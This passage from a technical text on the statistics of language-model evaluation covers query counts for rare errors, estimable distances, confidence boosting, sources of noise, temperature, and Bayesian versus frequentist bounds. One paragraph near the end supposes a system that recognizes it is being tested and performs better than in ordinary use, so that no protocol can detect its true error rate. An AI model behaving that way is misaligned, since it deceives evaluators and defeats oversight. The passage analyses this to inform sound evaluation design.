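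As with verdicts, no fixed number of queries is enough for every model, but here the difficulty comes from error rates near zero rather than near the threshold. If one model errs with probability p on every pair and another with probability 2p, then n queries to either one reveal an error with probability at most 2pn. When p is small enough, this probability is negligible, so the queries will rarely distinguish the two models even though their error rates differ by a factor of two.

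An absolute tolerance can limit the relative error if the error rate has a known lower bound. If every model in F has an error rate of at least 0.001, an absolute tolerance of 0.0001 ensures a relative error of at most 10%, but Hoeffding's inequality requires about 184 million queries at δ = 0.05. *Guaranteed Monte Carlo Methods for Bernoulli Random Variables* (2014) describes an attempt of this kind. It notes that an algorithm with a relative tolerance ε has to find at least a lower bound on the rate p, and that the Hoeffding approach needs on the order of 1/(pε)² samples, when 1/(pε²) should be enough.

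One difficulty is that the right sample size depends on p. *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables* (2022) gives the approximation 2(1 − p) ln(2/δ)/(pε²) and remarks that p is the very thing being estimated. The way out, as in the stopping rule from the previous section, is to let the number of samples depend on the results so far. Huber (2013), in *An unbiased estimate for the probability of heads on a coin*, constructs an estimate whose relative error has the same distribution whatever the value of p. The average number of samples is at most

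2 ln(2/δ)/(ε²p(1 − 4ε/3)).

For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.001, this is about 851,000 queries. Huber also proves a lower bound for every algorithm that works for all p below 1/2. This bound also grows as 1/p, and is about 84,000 queries for the same values. A model that fails once in 100,000 queries requires a hundred times as many queries by either bound, and with a perfect model the evaluator would wait forever for the first error.

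An evaluator who needs to fix the number of draws in advance can combine a relative tolerance with an absolute one. For example, the estimate might have to be within 10% of the true rate if that rate is at least 0.001, and within 0.0001 if it is smaller. About 762,000 random draws are then enough at δ = 0.05 for any model, including a perfect one. This number comes from Bernstein's inequality, which refines Hoeffding's by accounting for the small variance of rare events. Below 0.001 the evaluator gives up relative precision, just as a tester with two thresholds gives up the guarantee of a correct verdict when the rate lies between them.

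### When the capability is itself a distance

A language model assigns a probability to every text, and one way to judge it is to measure how far its distribution q is from the distribution q* of real texts. That distance is then the capability, and the error is still the absolute difference between the estimated and true values. In *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) study which distances an evaluator can estimate from a finite sample.

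Unlike in the addition test, the probability in Aiyer and colleagues' guarantee comes from the random draw of test texts. The evaluator knows q and draws the texts from q*, which is unknown. The model gives no answers. Aiyer and colleagues call a distance estimable if, for any ε and δ, some finite number of texts is enough to bring the estimate within ε of the true distance with probability at least 1 − δ, for every q and every q*.

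Their positive results are about distances based on tests. A test assigns each text a number between 0 and 1. For example, it might assign 1 to texts of at most 500 characters and 0 to longer ones. The distance between q and q* is the largest difference, over all tests in a given class, between a test's average result under q and its average result under q*.

For yes-or-no tests, the answer depends on the VC dimension of the class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the largest number v for which there are v texts on which the tests can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. The tests "is the text at most t characters long?", one for each t, have VC dimension 1. Any single text can get either answer, but no test in the class accepts a longer text and rejects a shorter one. If v is finite, the distance is estimable, and the number of texts needed is at most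 of the order

(v log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε².

If the class contains every possible yes-or-no test, the distance is the total variation distance. If there are also infinitely many possible texts, the class has infinite VC dimension, and no finite sample is enough to estimate the distance.

An evaluator can still use such a distance to compare two models roughly. Aiyer and colleagues show that, for any class of yes-or-no tests, some rule picks one of the two models so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model's distance from q* is at most three times the other model's distance, plus ε. For classes of infinite VC dimension, no rule can guarantee a factor below 3.

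The 3 comes from a standard argument. The evaluator finds the test in the class on which q₁ and q₂ differ most, estimates its average under q* from the sample, and picks the model whose average is closer to that estimate. Suppose this rule picks q₁, and ignore the sampling error. Let r be the distance from q₂ to q*. On the chosen test, q₂ is at most r away from q*, and so is q₁, because it was the closer of the two. The two models therefore differ by at most 2r on this test, and so on every test, since this is where they differ most. By the triangle inequality, q₁ is at most 2r + r = 3r from q*. The evaluator has to estimate only one average, so the size of the class doesn't matter.

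This result limits how much worse the chosen model can be, but it does not estimate how far either model is from q*. Both could be very far from it without the comparison showing this.

For the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, even a rough comparison is impossible. This divergence is the sum of q*(x) ln(q*(x)/q(x)) over all texts x. Aiyer and colleagues use an example with one common text and two rare ones. Suppose that q₁ gives one rare text a probability of one in a million and the other a probability smaller by a factor of e^M, and that q₂ swaps these two probabilities. If q₁ is the true distribution, its divergence is 0, while that of q₂ is about M/1,000,000, which is 100 for M = 100,000,000. Whichever distribution is the true one, a sample of 738 texts will contain only the common text more than 99.9% of the time. The evaluator can then only guess, and a wrong guess violates the guarantee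 for every factor, because any multiple of 0 is 0. A larger sample does not help, since the rare texts can be rarer still.

The same example rules out the Rényi divergences of order α > 1, which approach KL as α approaches 1. At order 2, M = 114 is already enough to give a divergence of about 100. These divergences have no upper limit, so a text that the sample will almost never contain can determine the result, just as a rare but enormous loss made every estimate of the mean fail in the previous section.

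Developers often report perplexity, a score based on the average of −log q(x) over a sample of test texts. The expected value of this average equals the KL divergence plus a constant that is the same for all models, so perplexity has the same problem. Aiyer and colleagues prove that perplexity can also fail to identify which of two models has the smaller total variation distance, however many times larger one distance is than the other. It ranks the two correctly if at least one of them gives every text nearly its true probability.

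Limiting the influence of rare texts is not always enough. The coverage profile is the probability, under q*, of drawing a text to which the model gives at most 1/N of its true probability. It lies between 0 and 1, but it has a threshold, which has the same consequences as a verdict's threshold. Let N = 2, and suppose a model gives some text probability 0.45. If the true probability is 0.9, the ratio of true probability to model probability is exactly 2, and the text adds 0.9 to the profile. If the true probability is 0.89999, the text adds nothing. Aiyer and colleagues show that evaluation becomes possible again if no text that can occur is too rare and every ratio stays at least some fixed margin away from N, a margin that serves the same purpose as Wang's gap.

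### Raising the confidence by repetition

If a protocol succeeds only two times in three and an evaluator wants a failure probability of 0.01, the evaluator can run it several times independently on the same model and combine the estimates. Averaging them is risky because the guarantee does not limit the error of a failed run, so a single very inaccurate estimate can make the average inaccurate too.

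When the estimates are numbers, taking the median of repeated runs keeps the tolerance at ε. If more than half of the runs land within ε of the true value, the median does too, because fewer than half of the estimates can lie above that range and fewer than half below it. If each of k independent runs succeeds with probability at least 2/3, then by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that half or fewer succeed is at most e^(−k/18), which is just under 0.01 for k = 83. This bound is loose, and an exact calculation shows that fewer than 50 runs are enough for the same 0.01.

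Repeating runs is a poor way to estimate an error rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, one run with ε = 0.05 and success probability 2/3 takes 359 queries, so 83 runs take 29,797, whereas a single run aimed at δ = 0.01 takes 1,060. Repetition is useful when an evaluator can prove little about a single run. In *Loss Minimization and Parameter Estimation with Heavy Tails*, Hsu and Sabato (2013) study losses that have no upper limit, assuming only a finite variance σ². If an evaluator splits n samples into groups and takes the median of the group averages, the error is at most 6σ√(⌈ln(1/δ)⌉/n) with probability at least 1 − δ, for a suitable number of groups and a large enough n. The plain average has no such guarantee, because for some distributions its error grows like 1/√δ as δ shrinks.

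A general output space has no median, because its points have no order. Hsu and Sabato use a central estimate instead. For each of the k estimates, they find the smallest radius around it that contains more than half of all the estimates, and they choose the estimate whose radius is smallest. With the same success probability of 2/3 per run, the chosen estimate lies within 3ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − e^(−k/18).

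1. Suppose that more than half of the estimates lie within ε of the true value. Call these the good ones. Any two of them are at most 2ε apart, so each good estimate has a radius of at most 2ε.
2. The chosen estimate has the smallest radius of all, so its radius is also at most 2ε.
3. More than half of the estimates lie within that radius of the chosen one, and more than half are good. Two majorities must overlap, so some good estimate is at most 2ε from the chosen one.
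4. That good estimate is at most ε from the true value, so by the triangle inequality the chosen estimate is at most 3ε from it.

Running the evaluation 83 times at tolerance ε gives δ = 0.01 at tolerance 3ε. For a final tolerance of 0.05, each run needs a tolerance of about 0.0167, which takes nine times as many queries as a run at 0.05 if the number of queries grows as 1/ε².

Hsu and Sabato show that this rule cannot guarantee a smaller factor. Let the true value be 0.05, and suppose ten runs return four estimates of 0, two of 0.10 and four of 0.20. Six of the ten are within 0.05 of the truth. Every estimate has the same radius, 0.10, so the rule may return 0.20, which is off by 0.15. The median is 0.10, which is off by only 0.05. Searching the whole output space for the point with the smallest radius, rather than only the estimates, lowers the factor to 2, because the true value has a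 radius of at most ε. But that search may be too slow to carry out.

Some output spaces avoid the loss even though they have no single order. If the distance between two risk profiles is the largest difference between their entries, the evaluator can take the median separately for each of the 1,000,000 pairs. When more than half of the estimated profiles are within ε of the true one in every entry, the profile of medians is too. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the central estimate is the majority verdict, which is correct whenever more than half of the runs are correct.

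## The two sources of randomness: the protocol's coins and the observed responses

An evaluation's estimate can be random for two reasons. The protocol may make random choices (its coins), such as which addition pairs to draw, and the responses may vary even when the items are fixed (response noise). An evaluation can have either source of randomness, both or neither, and the meaning of a small δ depends on which it has.

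### The distribution of the transcript

Write U for the protocol's coins, and imagine that the protocol tosses them all in advance and reads them off as it needs them. The coins and the record so far then determine the next item. Let R(l | i) be the probability that the model f gives the response l to item i. The probability of a complete record is a product:

Pr(u, i₁, l₁, …, iₙ, lₙ) = Pr(u) × ∏ₜ Pr(iₜ | u, i₁, l₁, …, iₜ₋₁, lₜ₋₁) × R(lₜ | iₜ).

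The factor for the choice of item is 1 if the protocol's rule picks iₜ at that point and 0 otherwise. Jie Wang uses the same product to prove the lower bound for two-threshold tests from the previous section.

To see how the product works, suppose the task family contains only 147 + 255 and 5 + 5. The model gets 147 + 255 wrong with probability 0.3 and always gets 5 + 5 right. The protocol tosses a fair coin to decide which sum to ask first. If the answer is wrong, it repeats that sum, and if the answer is right, it asks the other one. It then reports the share of wrong answers. This two-question protocol has five possible transcripts.

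| First query | Second query | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 255, wrong | 147 + 255, wrong | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045 | 1 |
| 147 + 255, wrong | 147 + 255, right | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.105 | 0.5 |
| 147 + 255, right | 5 + 5, right | 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35 | 0 |
| 5 + 5, right | 147 + 255, wrong | 0.5 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 5 + 5, right | 147 + 255, right | 0.5 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0 |

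The true error rate over the two sums is 0.15. At ε = 0.2, only an estimate of 0 is close enough, so the protocol succeeds with probability 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.7. The probability in the (ε, δ) definition is always the total probability of the transcripts that lead to a good estimate.

Nothing else in the setup is random. The model's response probabilities, the tasks and the true value C(f) are fixed before the test starts, and the estimator only computes a value from the transcript. U includes any coins the estimator uses. The evaluator may be unsure which model is under test, but the product has no factor for that uncertainty.

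A judge can also be random, for example if it is a second language model. Wu and colleagues define the judge as a fixed rule, but the product can include a random judge if R includes the judge's variation. Suppose the judge mistakes one in a hundred correct answers for wrong ones, and one in a hundred wrong answers for correct ones. It then marks the response to 147 + 255 wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.304. Because the judge is part of the task, 0.304 is also the true expected loss on that task.

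Suppose a second model gets 147 + 255 wrong with probability 0.1, compared with 0.3 for the first. The transcript with two wrong answers then has probability 0.045 under the first model and 0.005 under the second, a ratio of (0.3/0.1)² = 9. The coin's factor and the factors for the choice of items cancel because the protocol follows the same rule for both models, so all the evidence about the model comes from the response factors.

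Jie Wang's lower bound depends on this cancellation. The general bound is D(1 − δ‖δ) divided by the largest average amount that a single query can add to the logarithm of the ratio. In the example, the query 5 + 5 adds nothing, and the query 147 + 255 adds D(0.3‖0.1), or about 0.154, on average. At δ = 0.05, the bound is just over 17 queries when the first model is under test.

### Three wordings of one probability

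Wu and colleagues describe this probability in three ways. In the version of their paper that does not separate items from tasks, they define it over the protocol's internal randomness and the randomness of the observed responses. In the other version, the probability is "over all randomness and the randomness involved", which doesn't identify any source. For estimating a risk profile across several environments, they mention only the randomness of the queried data points in both versions.

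The proofs need the probability to cover the model's answers, which that last wording, taken literally, leaves out. In one proof, each environment consists of a single data point, and the model errs on each point with probability either 1/2 + 2ε or 1/2 − 2ε. A protocol could query the points in a fixed order, so that the data points added no randomness. Its estimates could still miss because the answers are random, and the proof counts those misses as failures. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues take the probability over the protocol's transcript, which covers both sources and is the natural reading throughout.

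The two versions also classify the draw of an item differently. In the version without separate items, a query specifies a task and the item is drawn inside the query, so the draw counts as response randomness. In the other version, the protocol draws the item, so the draw is one of the protocol's coins. In both versions, if addition is a single task with all pairs equally likely, a query produces a wrong answer with probability equal to the average of μ(a, b) over the million pairs. The 738 queries from Hoeffding's inequality therefore give the same guarantee under either version.

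The classification affects which protocols are possible. If a query can name only the whole addition task, each query draws a new pair, so the evaluator cannot choose to repeat one. Repeating a pair requires either control over the items or a task family with a separate task for each pair. Repeated answers to the same pair let an evaluator separate response noise from randomness in which pairs are drawn.

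### A fixed list and a model that never varies

Suppose the items form a fixed list and every model in F always gives the same answer to the same item. Every factor in the product is then 0 or 1, and each model has only one possible transcript. The success probability is therefore 1 if the estimate is within ε of the true value and 0 otherwise. In this case δ has no effect, so a protocol that meets the guarantee at δ = 0.99 also meets it at δ = 0.0001.

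Let F contain every deterministic model of the 1,000,000 additions, and let the list contain 738 pairs. A model that gets all 738 right could still be wrong on any number of the other 999,262. The safest estimate of its error rate is the midpoint of the possible values, which can be off by 0.4996, barely better than the 0.5 an evaluator can guarantee without any queries.

To bring the tolerance down to 0.05, the list needs 900,000 pairs, because the 100,000 unseen pairs can still change the overall score by up to 0.1. Choosing later pairs based on earlier answers doesn't help, because a protocol without coins always selects the same pairs as long as every answer is right. For a family this rich, a fixed benchmark gives a model's exact score on the benchmark but almost no guarantee about the remaining pairs. In a narrower family, the answers on the list may restrict how the model can answer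 the remaining pairs.

### Random items and a model that never varies

If the evaluator instead draws the 738 pairs at random, the same deterministic models satisfy the guarantee at ε = δ = 0.05. The model's answer to each pair is still fixed, and only the choice of pairs is random. The value of δ means that at most 5% of the possible draws, weighted by their probability, give a misleading estimate.

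The standard error of an estimate is its standard deviation, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from its mean. Here it is √(μ(1 − μ)/n), where μ is the true error rate and n is the number of draws. With 738 draws, it is at most 1.8 percentage points.

Repeating the test on the same pairs produces the same score, even if those pairs are unrepresentative. A repeatable score is therefore no evidence that the estimate is close to the true error rate.

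### A fixed list and a model that varies

If the list is fixed and the answers are random, the estimate approaches the model's expected score on that list. The earlier model, which guesses the carry when the tens digits add to 9, has a true error rate of 0.05. If a fixed list of 100 pairs contains 20 such pairs, twice their usual share, the model's expected error rate on the list is 0.10.

Hoeffding's inequality also holds for independent responses with different means. With ten answers per pair, the measured rate lies within 0.043 of 0.10 with probability at least 95%. With a thousand, it lies within 0.0043 with the same probability, so more repetitions concentrate the measured rate around 0.10 and do not bring it near 0.05.

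Sometimes the evaluator needs only the expected score on the list. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) gives the example of a driving knowledge test whose questions are public. Important open problems are another example, since people want solutions to those particular problems. In these cases the list is the whole task family, and response noise is the only relevant randomness.

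### Random items and a model that varies

Most evaluations of language models are meant to measure performance on a wider family of questions than the ones they include, and a model's answers to the same question can also vary. Suppose the evaluator draws n items independently from the task's distribution Q and asks for k answers to each. Let μ(I) be the probability of a wrong answer on item I, and let μ be its average over Q. The estimate Ĉ is the share of wrong answers among all nk answers.

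Two quantities determine its variance. The between-item variance, σ²_between, is the variance of μ(I) across items, and is large when some items are much harder than others. The within-item variance, σ²_within, is the average across items of μ(I)(1 − μ(I)), the variance of a single response to a fixed item.

1. Take one item, and let A be the share of wrong answers among its k responses. Its deviation from μ splits into two parts: A − μ = (A − μ(I)) + (μ(I) − μ).
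2. Square both sides and average. The cross term vanishes, because A has mean μ(I) once the item is fixed.
3. The first square averages to σ²_within/k, since averaging k independent answers divides their variance by k. The second averages to σ²_between.
4. Averaging over n independent items divides the total by n.

The result is

Var(Ĉ) = (σ²_between + σ²_within/k)/n.

Suppose a model solves half of the items with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. Then σ²_between = 0.16 and σ²_within = 0.09. With 100 items and ten answers each, the variance of the average score is (0.16 + 0.009)/100 = 0.00169, so the standard error is 4.1 percentage points. If the target is only the expected score on those 100 items, the between-item variance doesn't count and the standard error is 0.95 points.

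Both standard errors describe the same 1,000 responses. An evaluator who reports the smaller one for the whole task family understates the standard error by a factor of more than four. It is also a mistake to put n = 1,000 into Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a tolerance of 0.043 at δ = 0.05. The ten answers to one item share its difficulty, so they are not independent draws from the task, and the actual chance that the estimate misses by more than 0.043 is about 30%. Hoeffding's inequality does apply to the averages for the 100 items, so n should be 100.

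If new items cost nothing, it is best to ask each one only once, as the standard errors for 1,000 queries show.

| Items | Answers per item | Standard error for the task family | Standard error for the fixed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points | 0.95 points |
| 100 | 10 | 4.1 points | 0.95 points |
| 10 | 100 | 12.7 points | 0.95 points |

Repeated answers make sense when items are expensive to write. If a new item costs c times as much as one more answer, minimizing the variance for a given budget gives

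k = √(c × σ²_within/σ²_between).

In the example, if an item costs a hundred times as much as an answer, it is worth collecting seven or eight answers per item. Collecting more answers on the same 100 items cannot bring the standard error below 4.0 points, because it does not reduce the variance between items.

With one answer per item, the total variance is always μ(1 − μ)/n, because each response is 0 or 1. The three invented models from the first section differ greatly in how much of this variance comes from each source.

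| Model | Error rate | Between-item variance | Within-item variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips on every pair with probability 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.000999 |
| Always wrong when the two numbers are equal | 0.001 | 0.000999 | 0 |
| Guesses the carry when the tens digits add to 9 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.025 |

Asking about each pair ten times reduces the variance tenfold for the model that sometimes errs on any pair, but leaves it unchanged for the model that fails on equal numbers. If each model answers n independently drawn pairs once each, the number of wrong answers has the same distribution for both. The evaluator needs at least two answers to some pairs to measure how much of the variance comes from the draw of pairs and how much from the model's responses.

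### Measured noise on real benchmarks

Sida Wang, a researcher at Meta, divides the randomness in the same way but calls the two parts "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions, and "prediction noise", which comes from the model's varying answers. Wang mainly measures the difference between two models' scores on the same questions. He finds that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in such comparisons, and that averaging several answers per question therefore makes small differences much easier to detect.

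This result does not carry over to a single model's score. Suppose a second model has the same error probability on every item as the 0.9/0.1 model above. Unusually hard items lower both scores equally, so the between-item variance cancels in the difference. With 100 items and ten answers each, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points if the models share the items and 5.8 points if each gets its own draw. Averaging many more answers per item would bring the error of the paired difference close to zero, but each model's score would still have a standard error of 4.0 points as an estimate for the task family.

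Real models are similar enough for much of this cancellation to occur. Sida Wang used about 1,000 answers per question on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and found that the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from the answers. The ratio was about one sixth for two training runs from the same starting checkpoint, tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from GitHub. In that case, averaging 36 answers per question would make the two standard errors equal and bring their combined standard error to √2/6, or about 0.24, of the original standard error from the answers.

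The gain was smaller on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half the problems, a conventional comparison treats the two scores as unrelated and requires an 11-point difference for significance at the 5% level. Comparing answers question by question and averaging lowers that to between two and four points.

For single scores, the same paper's model of question difficulty is more informative. Sida Wang finds that if the average accuracy is p, the accuracies on individual questions roughly follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, in which most questions are either very easy or very hard. This distribution has variance p(1 − p)/2, half of the total variance p(1 − p) of a single response. The other half is within-item variance, so averaging any number of answers per question can at most halve the total. For 100 questions and an accuracy of 50%, the standard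 error falls from 5.0 points to no less than 3.5.

Even that may be optimistic, because the fit pools answers from several models of similar accuracy, and differences between those models look like response noise. A single model probably has less within-item variance, so it gains less from averaging. The fit is also worse on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU when models do little better than guessing.

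After running a benchmark several times, an evaluator can estimate response noise more precisely by averaging the variance of the answers to each question than by computing the spread of the final scores, which ignores which questions changed. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, where every response was a fair coin toss, Sida Wang found that the estimate from final scores had about 500 times the variance of the per-question estimate.

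Between-item variance needs a correction because each question's measured accuracy comes from only k answers, so part of the spread across questions is response noise. In the 0.9/0.1 example with k = 10, the measured accuracies have variance 0.169 instead of 0.16, and the evaluator has to subtract an estimate of the extra 0.009. The correction is crucial in paired comparisons, where the between-item part can be very small. With five answers per question on MATH500, omitting it gave relative errors of about 70%, even when Sida Wang resampled the questions to a set of 2,000.

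### Temperature and repeatability

A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time. It computes a score zⱼ for each possible token j and picks token j with probability proportional to e^(zⱼ/T), where T is the temperature, a setting the user can often choose. Suppose that 402 and 302 are single tokens, and that at T = 1 the model answers 147 + 255 with 402 70% of the time and with 302 the other 30%. At T = 0.2 it answers 402 about 98.6% of the time. As T approaches zero, the probability of 402 approaches 100%, and "temperature zero" means always picking the token with the highest score.

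On a pair where the wrong token has the higher score, the same change makes the model almost always wrong. Lowering the temperature therefore pushes the error probability on each item towards 0 or 1, which turns within-item variance into between-item variance. Sida Wang observed this shift in paired comparisons on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from the answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

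A lower temperature can make an estimate for the task family less precise. Suppose the 0.9/0.1 model always gives its more likely result at temperature zero, so it solves half of the items every time and never solves the other half. The within-item variance falls to zero, so repeated runs on the same items agree perfectly, but the between-item variance rises from 0.16 to 0.25. With 100 items, the standard error is 5.0 points however many times the evaluator repeats each one, compared with 4.1 points for ten answers per item at the original temperature.

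Changing the temperature can also change the true value, because the framework counts a model at a new temperature as a different model. If a model solves every item with probability 0.6, and at temperature zero it always gives the right answer, its error rate drops from 0.4 to 0. Sida Wang makes the same point about majority voting, where a system generates many answers and submits the most common one. Averaging the scores of several answers, by contrast, leaves the expected score unchanged.

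Even temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can matter. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If the software that runs a model adds the same numbers in a different order between runs, the token scores can change slightly. When the top two tokens are nearly tied, this may change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

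An evaluator who wants to treat a model as deterministic should therefore check whether its answers vary, for example by drawing 100 items at random and asking each one twice. The two answers need to be computed separately, since a stored copy of the first would always match. If the true rate of disagreement were 3% or more, the chance of seeing no disagreement would be less than 5%. Seeing none does not rule out a lower rate.

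### What the product form assumes

In the product, the probability of a response depends only on the current item. In general, it could also depend on all earlier items and responses, and the last factor would then be R(lₜ | i₁, l₁, …, iₜ₋₁, lₜ₋₁, iₜ). Jie Wang assumes that each response is independent of earlier turns once the query is fixed, as do Wu and colleagues in their lower-bound proofs.

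Language models can satisfy this condition better than people can. Sida Wang notes that a language model can produce independent answers to the same question, whereas people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts. The model's answers are independent only if every query starts without the earlier conversation or any stored results.

If a system returns stored answers, ten answers to an item contain no more information than one. For the 0.9/0.1 model on 100 fixed items, an evaluator who treated the ten answers as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.95 points, but the true figure would be 3.0.

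Links between answers to different items do more damage, because adding items may not remove them. Suppose every response has variance 0.25 and every two responses have a correlation of 0.01. The variance of the average is

(0.25/n) × (1 + 0.01(n − 1)).

For n = 738, the standard error is 5.3 points, compared with 1.8 for independent responses, and adding items never brings it below 5. Such a correlation could arise if a disturbance made the system slightly better or worse for a whole session. Training creates a similar correlation across models. Sida Wang points out that the random seed used in training affects a model's answers to all questions together, whereas the seed for each answer can affect one question at a time. The training seed doesn't matter for claims about a fixed model, whose training is already over, but it does for claims about a training method, because one trained model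 is only one sample of what the method can produce.

A system may also change during the test, for instance by learning from earlier questions. Part of Hoeffding's argument still works, because the bound in its second step applies to each response in turn, given everything that came before. Each query has an error probability given the record so far, and with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2nε²), the measured error rate lies within ε of the average of these n probabilities. That average describes the system during this test, and its error rate may be different before or afterwards.

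Finally, a system could recognize that it is under test and behave differently. Suppose two systems behave identically during tests, each erring on 1% of additions, but in ordinary use one errs on 20% and the other still errs on 1%. Their transcripts have the same distribution under every protocol, so the total variation distance between those distributions is zero, while their error rates in ordinary use differ by 0.19. By the earlier condition on two models, no protocol can meet the guarantee for both systems with a tolerance below 0.095 and δ below 1/2, however many queries it makes.

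The product form can still hold when a system remembers earlier questions or recognizes a test, provided that "item" includes everything that can affect the answer. If earlier questions matter, the evaluator can treat a whole conversation as one item, and n then counts conversations. If the system reacts to signs of testing, those signs are part of the item, and the system's response probabilities depend only on the item. The evaluator then has to draw items that look exactly like those in ordinary use, because otherwise the test samples from the wrong distribution Q.

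## Why the model is fixed and not random

The (ε, δ) definition requires a small failure probability for each model in F separately. An evaluator could instead treat the model as a random draw from some population and require a small failure probability only on average. Suppose 96% of models add perfectly and the other 4% get every sum wrong. A protocol that always reports an error rate of 0, without querying the model, is right for 96% of models, so it meets the averaged guarantee at δ = 0.05. But it misses every broken model, even though the point of testing is to find them and a single query would be enough to do so.

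Let π be a prior, meaning a probability distribution over F, and let r(f) be the probability that the protocol misses by more than ε when f is under test. The definition requires r(f) ≤ δ for every f, while the averaged guarantee requires only that the mean of r(f) under π is at most δ. A protocol that meets the definition therefore meets the averaged guarantee for every prior, but the reverse is not true. With a mean of 0.05, the protocol could still fail at least half the time on up to 10% of models drawn from π, which is the most that Markov's inequality allows.

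The averaged guarantee also depends on choosing the right π. If a new training method breaks 10% of models instead of 4%, the protocol that makes no queries fails 10% of the time, and its reports look the same as before. A developer also changes π by deciding which models to submit.

### The case for a prior

Bayesian statisticians accept this dependence because a prior lets them calculate what people usually want to know after a test, the probability that this model's error rate lies in this interval. The (ε, δ) guarantee doesn't give that probability, because it treats the error rate as a constant with no probability distribution. Bayesians use Bayes' rule to update the prior on the transcript, and the resulting posterior gives a probability for every possible range of error rates.

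Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, propose putting a uniform prior on a language model's accuracy θ, so all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely at the start. After S correct answers to N independent questions, the posterior is the Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^S(1 − θ)^(N−S). Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves a 95% credible interval, which contains θ with posterior probability 95%.

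The method extends to problems where standard alternatives are hard to find. To compare two models, an evaluator can draw many pairs of accuracies from the two posteriors. The share of pairs in which model A's accuracy is higher estimates the probability that A is better. Bowyer and colleagues also apply the method to grouped questions, such as several questions about one passage of text. They give each group its own accuracy, which varies around the model's overall accuracy. Of the methods they compared, only this one had the right coverage at every sample size.

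Others have made similar proposals. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) covers answers with several possible grades and lets evaluators include earlier evidence in the prior when they can justify it. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) estimates a separate pass rate for each prompt. In one run, an agent passed 17 of 27 web-search questions from the GAIA benchmark, but the most probable number of questions with a pass rate above 0.9 was only 6, because an agent can pass a question once by luck. On a separate set of 15 tasks, the agent failed four in a run where the model always chose its most likely token. The posterior still gave a 90% probability that the agent solves even the hardest task in at least 3% of attempts.

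Bowyer and colleagues tested their intervals by simulation. They drew 100 values of θ from the uniform prior, generated 200 sets of answers for each value at each of four sample sizes, and counted how often an interval contained θ. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the usual normal approximation contained θ only 92.5% of the time, while the Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

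This test measures coverage averaged over θ. When the simulation and the analysis use the same prior, Bayesian intervals have exactly the right average coverage by construction, but their coverage can be lower for some values of θ. Bowyer and colleagues also ran simulations in which models tended to be good or bad while the analysis kept its uniform prior, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the normal approximation. That is good evidence for using them on small benchmarks, but it doesn't guarantee their coverage for every model.

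### No failures in 20 trials

The two approaches often give similar numbers. Suppose a model answers 20 independently drawn additions correctly. Without a prior, the evaluator can find the largest error rate p at which 20 correct answers would have at least a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 13.9%. This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to the rate of harmful outputs.

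With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the error rate exceeds p is (1 − p)²¹. This equals 0.05 when p is about 13.3%. The prior has the same effect as one more correct answer. After 738 correct answers, the bounds with and without the prior are both about 0.405%.

For some models, the small difference at 20 trials makes the Bayesian bound too low more than 5% of the time. A model with a true error rate just above 13.3%, for example, gets through 20 additions without an error 5.8% of the time, and the Bayesian bound is then too low. The bound without a prior is too low at most 5% of the time, whatever the error rate.

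Other priors change the answer much more. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is perfect, and that otherwise all error rates are equally likely. After 20 correct answers, the probability that the model is perfect is 21/22, or 95.5%, so the 95% upper bound on its error rate is zero. But a model with an error rate of 5% gets 20 additions right 36% of the time, and the evaluator would then report a bound of zero.

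The effect of a uniform prior depends on which quantity it is placed on. A uniform prior on the overall error rate treats all its values as equally likely. If the evaluator instead puts an independent uniform prior on the error probability of each of the 1,000,000 pairs, they are nearly sure before the test that the overall error rate is very close to 0.5, because the average of a million independent uniform numbers almost always is. After 738 correct answers to different pairs, the expected error rate is still 0.4999, because under this prior answers to some pairs carry no information about the rest. Linking the pairs through a shared overall accuracy, as Bowyer and colleagues do for groups of questions, avoids this.

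An evaluator can also report how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another and leave the prior to the reader. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates this for tests that find no harmful output. The odds of a harm rate of 0.5% against one of 1% double after 138 prompts without harmful output and increase tenfold after 458, which would bring a reader who started at odds of 1 to 10 to even odds.

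The choice between the approaches depends partly on purpose. For a small internal benchmark, a credible interval with a mild prior is easy to compute and understand. A guarantee that holds for every model is more useful for a certificate, which has to convince people who disagree about the prior, including a regulator who suspects that the developer chose it to suit the model. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents the evalstats software, adopts a framework without priors, although it describes one of its own recommendations as evidence for Bayesian methods.

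### What 1 − δ does not mean after the test

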